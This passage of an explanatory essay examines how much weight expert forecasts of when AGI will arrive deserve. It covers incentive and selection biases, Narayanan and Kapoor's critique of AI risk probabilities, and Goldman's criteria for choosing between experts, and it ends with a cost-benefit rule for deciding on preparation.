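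When a company leader says that AGI is three years away, the claim deserves less weight because investors would like to hear it whether or not it is true. By the same reasoning, a statement that goes against the speaker's interest deserves more weight, such as Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its researchers.

The best reply to worries about bias is that motives affect what people say in public more than what they believe, and surveys such as ESPAI publish answers anonymously. Academics also have motives to give late dates, because they risk ridicule if they give early ones and may have spent their careers on methods that AGI would make obsolete. But the financial incentive to give early dates is much stronger, since they can be worth billions of dollars to a company and late dates are seldom profitable.

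Goldman thinks a bias shared across a field is harder for outsiders to detect than one person's financial interest. Colleagues who confirm an expert's opinion may have the same bias. Researchers may also exaggerate their evidence to outsiders when their field competes for funding.

### Who joins the field

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a person's predicted date for AGI as a result of both their knowledge of AI and their initial optimism. Optimists are more likely to choose a career in AI, and even more likely to work on AGI. This would make the experts' average date too early even if they all reasoned well after joining the field. In historical predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median researcher elsewhere in AI.

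AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* suggests that the gap could also come from the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, or from real expertise. If AGI is coming soon, those who work on it may notice first, other AI researchers next and the public last. The historical dates fall in roughly that order, but selection would produce the same order, so the order alone can't show which explanation is right.

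When researchers join an AI company because they already expect AGI soon, their belief is weaker evidence that AGI is near, but it is still evidence. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of a company's researchers would expect AGI soon if it were near, and 70% would expect it even if it weren't. One researcher's belief then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.14. If the figures in a skeptical university department were 20% and 5%, the ratio for a believer there would be 4. A rare belief among people who are hard to convince can therefore be better evidence than a common one among people who joined because they held it.

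Changes in experts' forecasts are also informative. Selection happens when people join a group, so it can explain why the group starts out with early dates, but not why the same members later change them. LEAP's repeated surveys are therefore more useful on this point than a new sample of enthusiasts would be.

Selection can also affect forecasts of late AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is far off may become an economist or work on narrow algorithms, and then appear in a survey as an independent skeptic. But most people in those fields did not choose them because of when they expect AGI, so the effect is probably weaker than it is among staff at companies trying to build AGI.

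The public is also more likely to hear early predictions than late ones. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so readers will conclude that everyone expects it by then. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance* adds that people prefer to repeat shockingly early dates because a date in the 2100s is dull. Surveys avoid this bias by asking everyone on a list. Their results are still sensitive to wording, but that is as much a reason to doubt the late dates as the early ones.

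### Whether the probabilities have a basis

The best-known case against using such numbers in policy is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in 2024 by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They say nobody would take them seriously if they announced, without showing evidence, an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability has to be able to explain to the public where that probability came from.

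They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in three ways:

- **From past cases.** Car insurers look at the accidents of similar drivers. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar cases.
- **From a theory.** Astronomers can work out how often large asteroids hit the Earth from the frequency of small impacts. AI has no comparable theory. Some people estimate the computing power AGI will need from the human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions far weaker than those about asteroids.
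- **From a track record.** A forecaster who has often been right may deserve trust without giving reasons. But nobody can test this for very small probabilities.

They support the last point with a calculation. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a probability below 1% and so greatly exaggerates one-in-a-million risks. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under the Brier score, and about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

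Their essay is about extinction, and only part of it applies to AGI dates. The lack of similar cases and of a good theory is a problem for both. Their objection to pooling forecasts also applies, and it is the correlation problem again, because averaging doesn't help if most forecasters share a bias and none has a sound basis for a number. Their calculation doesn't apply, because a 10% or 50% chance of AGI within ten years is far from one in a million.

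Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores and economic effects. They think someone who predicted earlier milestones well is likely to predict later ones well. They object to forecasts of AGI because its definition is either too vague or too easy to meet. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question required little more than passing graduate exams. LEAP's 2026 definition covers nearly every non-physical job, so it is much harder to dismiss as too easy.

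Narayanan and Kapoor have since distinguished more sharply between AI technology and its effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that AI's technical progress is more predictable than its effects on society. They call Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say he was mostly wrong about the social effects. They are therefore less skeptical of predictions about when AI will reach AGI-level capabilities than of predictions about what would happen next.

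Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities are useful even for events that have never happened. Hickman works for Metaculus, so she has a stake in the question. She sees accountability as one advantage, because people can check who has forecast AI progress well.

A reader of the 2024 essay made what may be the strongest objection, that if forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary. Likewise, anyone who says there is no basis for a 50% chance of AGI by 2036 has no basis for saying 2% either. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on people who want to limit others' freedom, so they deliberately leave aside the reasons why forecasts might be too low. That rule is reasonable for deciding whether to ban something, but it doesn't help estimate when AGI will arrive.

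### Views of technological change

Some of the disagreement may have little to do with AI. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who expect AGI to transform society soon, and those who doubt it, disagree mainly about history. They identify three questions that each side has to answer and that technical knowledge cannot settle:

- Can a machine be intelligent, and could anyone tell?
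- How far ahead can people sensibly predict technology?
- Will progress speed up, continue steadily or slow down?

The futurists Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis have long disagreed about whether technological progress will remain exponential. Kurzweil thinks it will, with each new technology taking over when the last one levels off. Modis thinks all such growth eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so the same data can support both views.

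Fisher and Severini criticize both sides. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from trends such as coal output to predict that progress would become almost infinitely fast by 2025. Modis made the opposite mistake in 2005, when he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%. In the United States it has passed 90%. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) describes a more recent case of underestimating a trend. A paper argued that growth in the length of tasks AI can do was about to level off, and on the same day OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the trend.

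If Fisher and Severini are right, a survey of AI researchers partly measures their views on the philosophy of history, a subject in which they have no special training. If a thousand researchers share an assumption about exponential progress, their errors would also be highly correlated. Fisher and Severini recommend also consulting historians, philosophers and political theorists.

Fisher and Severini say that expecting AGI soon requires believing that progress will stay exponential over the long term, but a forecast for 2036 requires only ten more years of fast progress. Their question about whether machines can be truly intelligent also matters little for HLMI or LEAP's definition, because both depend on what machines can do. They quote the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that an AI that learns from people will not do better than people where there is no good information about the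 right result. AI has since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, but mathematics offers a clear test of success, so Acemoglu could still be right about management or teaching.

Fisher and Severini also point out that belief in AGI can be self-reinforcing. If companies and governments think a rival will build it first, they spend more on building it themselves, which could bring the date forward. But spending can't guarantee success when nobody knows what the main obstacle is, as cancer research showed after 1971.

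### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

Goldman asks how a layperson who lacks the expertise to judge an issue directly can choose between experts who disagree. He proposes five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. The table applies them to three groups that forecast AGI.

| Test | Company researchers | Academic AI researchers | Superforecasters |
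|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Some detailed papers, but part of the evidence is secret | Open debate, but survey answers come without reasons | Written reasons in the 2022 tournament, mostly without models |
| Agreement | Probably common, but colleagues share information and assumptions | Deeply divided | Close to the LEAP experts' median in 2026 |
| Credentials | Building the best models | Research on AI | Accuracy in forecasting, but little training in AI |
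| Interests | Pay and careers depend on progress | Funding and reputation, in both directions | Prizes for accuracy |
| Track record | Leaders slightly too optimistic; little known about staff | About right on narrow tasks up to 2023, far too late on mathematics | Strong on geopolitics, too cautious about AI |

Experts' arguments are difficult for a layperson to judge because so many of the claims are technical, so Goldman suggests watching how the experts argue. If one side keeps answering objections and the other does not reply, the first probably knows more. He warns that quick, polished speakers can seem to know more when they don't, which is a good reason to prefer written exchanges to podcasts.

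Credentials are also weak evidence that someone can forecast AGI. A doctorate or a job at a leading company shows that other experts think someone is good at AI research. Only the superforecasters have a credential for forecasting, and they earned it mostly on questions about the next few months.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best test of expertise, because a layperson can often check a prediction that only an expert could have made. For example, hardly anyone in 2001 could work out whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. No group has such a record for AGI, so each group has to be judged by its forecasts of narrower milestones.

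No group is strongest on every criterion. Company researchers have the best information about the next year or two, but also the strongest motives to exaggerate. Academics have weaker motives, but the survey evidence from them is three years old and their forecasts about mathematics were badly wrong. Superforecasters have the least to gain from any particular answer, but they know the least about AI. Because the groups have different weaknesses, agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement within one. In 2026 the LEAP experts and superforecasters agreed on dates around 2050, but they were on the same panel and had probably seen much of the same public evidence.

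### Setting a date and justifying preparation

Expert belief may justify preparing for AGI even if it is too unreliable to predict when AGI will arrive. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to a plane that 30% of experts say will explode and 70% say won't. Nobody would board that plane just because the experts disagreed.

The comparison works because staying off a plane costs little. More generally, if a measure costs *C* and would save *S* if AGI arrives within ten years, it is worth taking when

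$$p > \frac{C}{S}$$

where *p* is the probability that AGI arrives in that time. (This assumes the measure is useless otherwise.) Suppose *S* is $20 billion. A measure that costs $1 billion is worthwhile at any probability above 5%, so it makes no difference whether the right figure is 10% or 18%. A measure that costs $3 billion needs 15%, so a likelihood ratio of 2 for expert belief would be enough to change the decision. One that costs $10 billion needs 50%, and no plausible reading of the surveys would take someone from 10% to that.

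This is why people can distrust the dates and still agree on steps that require little sacrifice, such as measuring what AI can do or planning for job losses. Grace's suggestion to study the question more closely is one of the least demanding. Stopping AI development would require a much larger sacrifice, because people would lose whatever benefits it would have brought. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restricting it would probably increase the danger.

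The calculation can also mislead. If *S* is large enough, for example because it counts every person who might ever live, even a tiny probability will justify almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The chance of AGI within ten years isn't tiny on most estimates, but *S* is usually a guess too, and a tenfold error in *S* matters as much as a tenfold error in the probability.

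Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that would help across a wide range of probabilities, including very low ones. The reader who raised the problem of uncertainty would add that the policies should also help if the danger is high. If a policy would help in both cases, a government doesn't need to know whether company staff or academics are right about when AGI will arrive. It does need a date for decisions whose value depends on timing, such as building a power station that takes ten years to complete or setting up a pension plan that assumes forty more years of wages.
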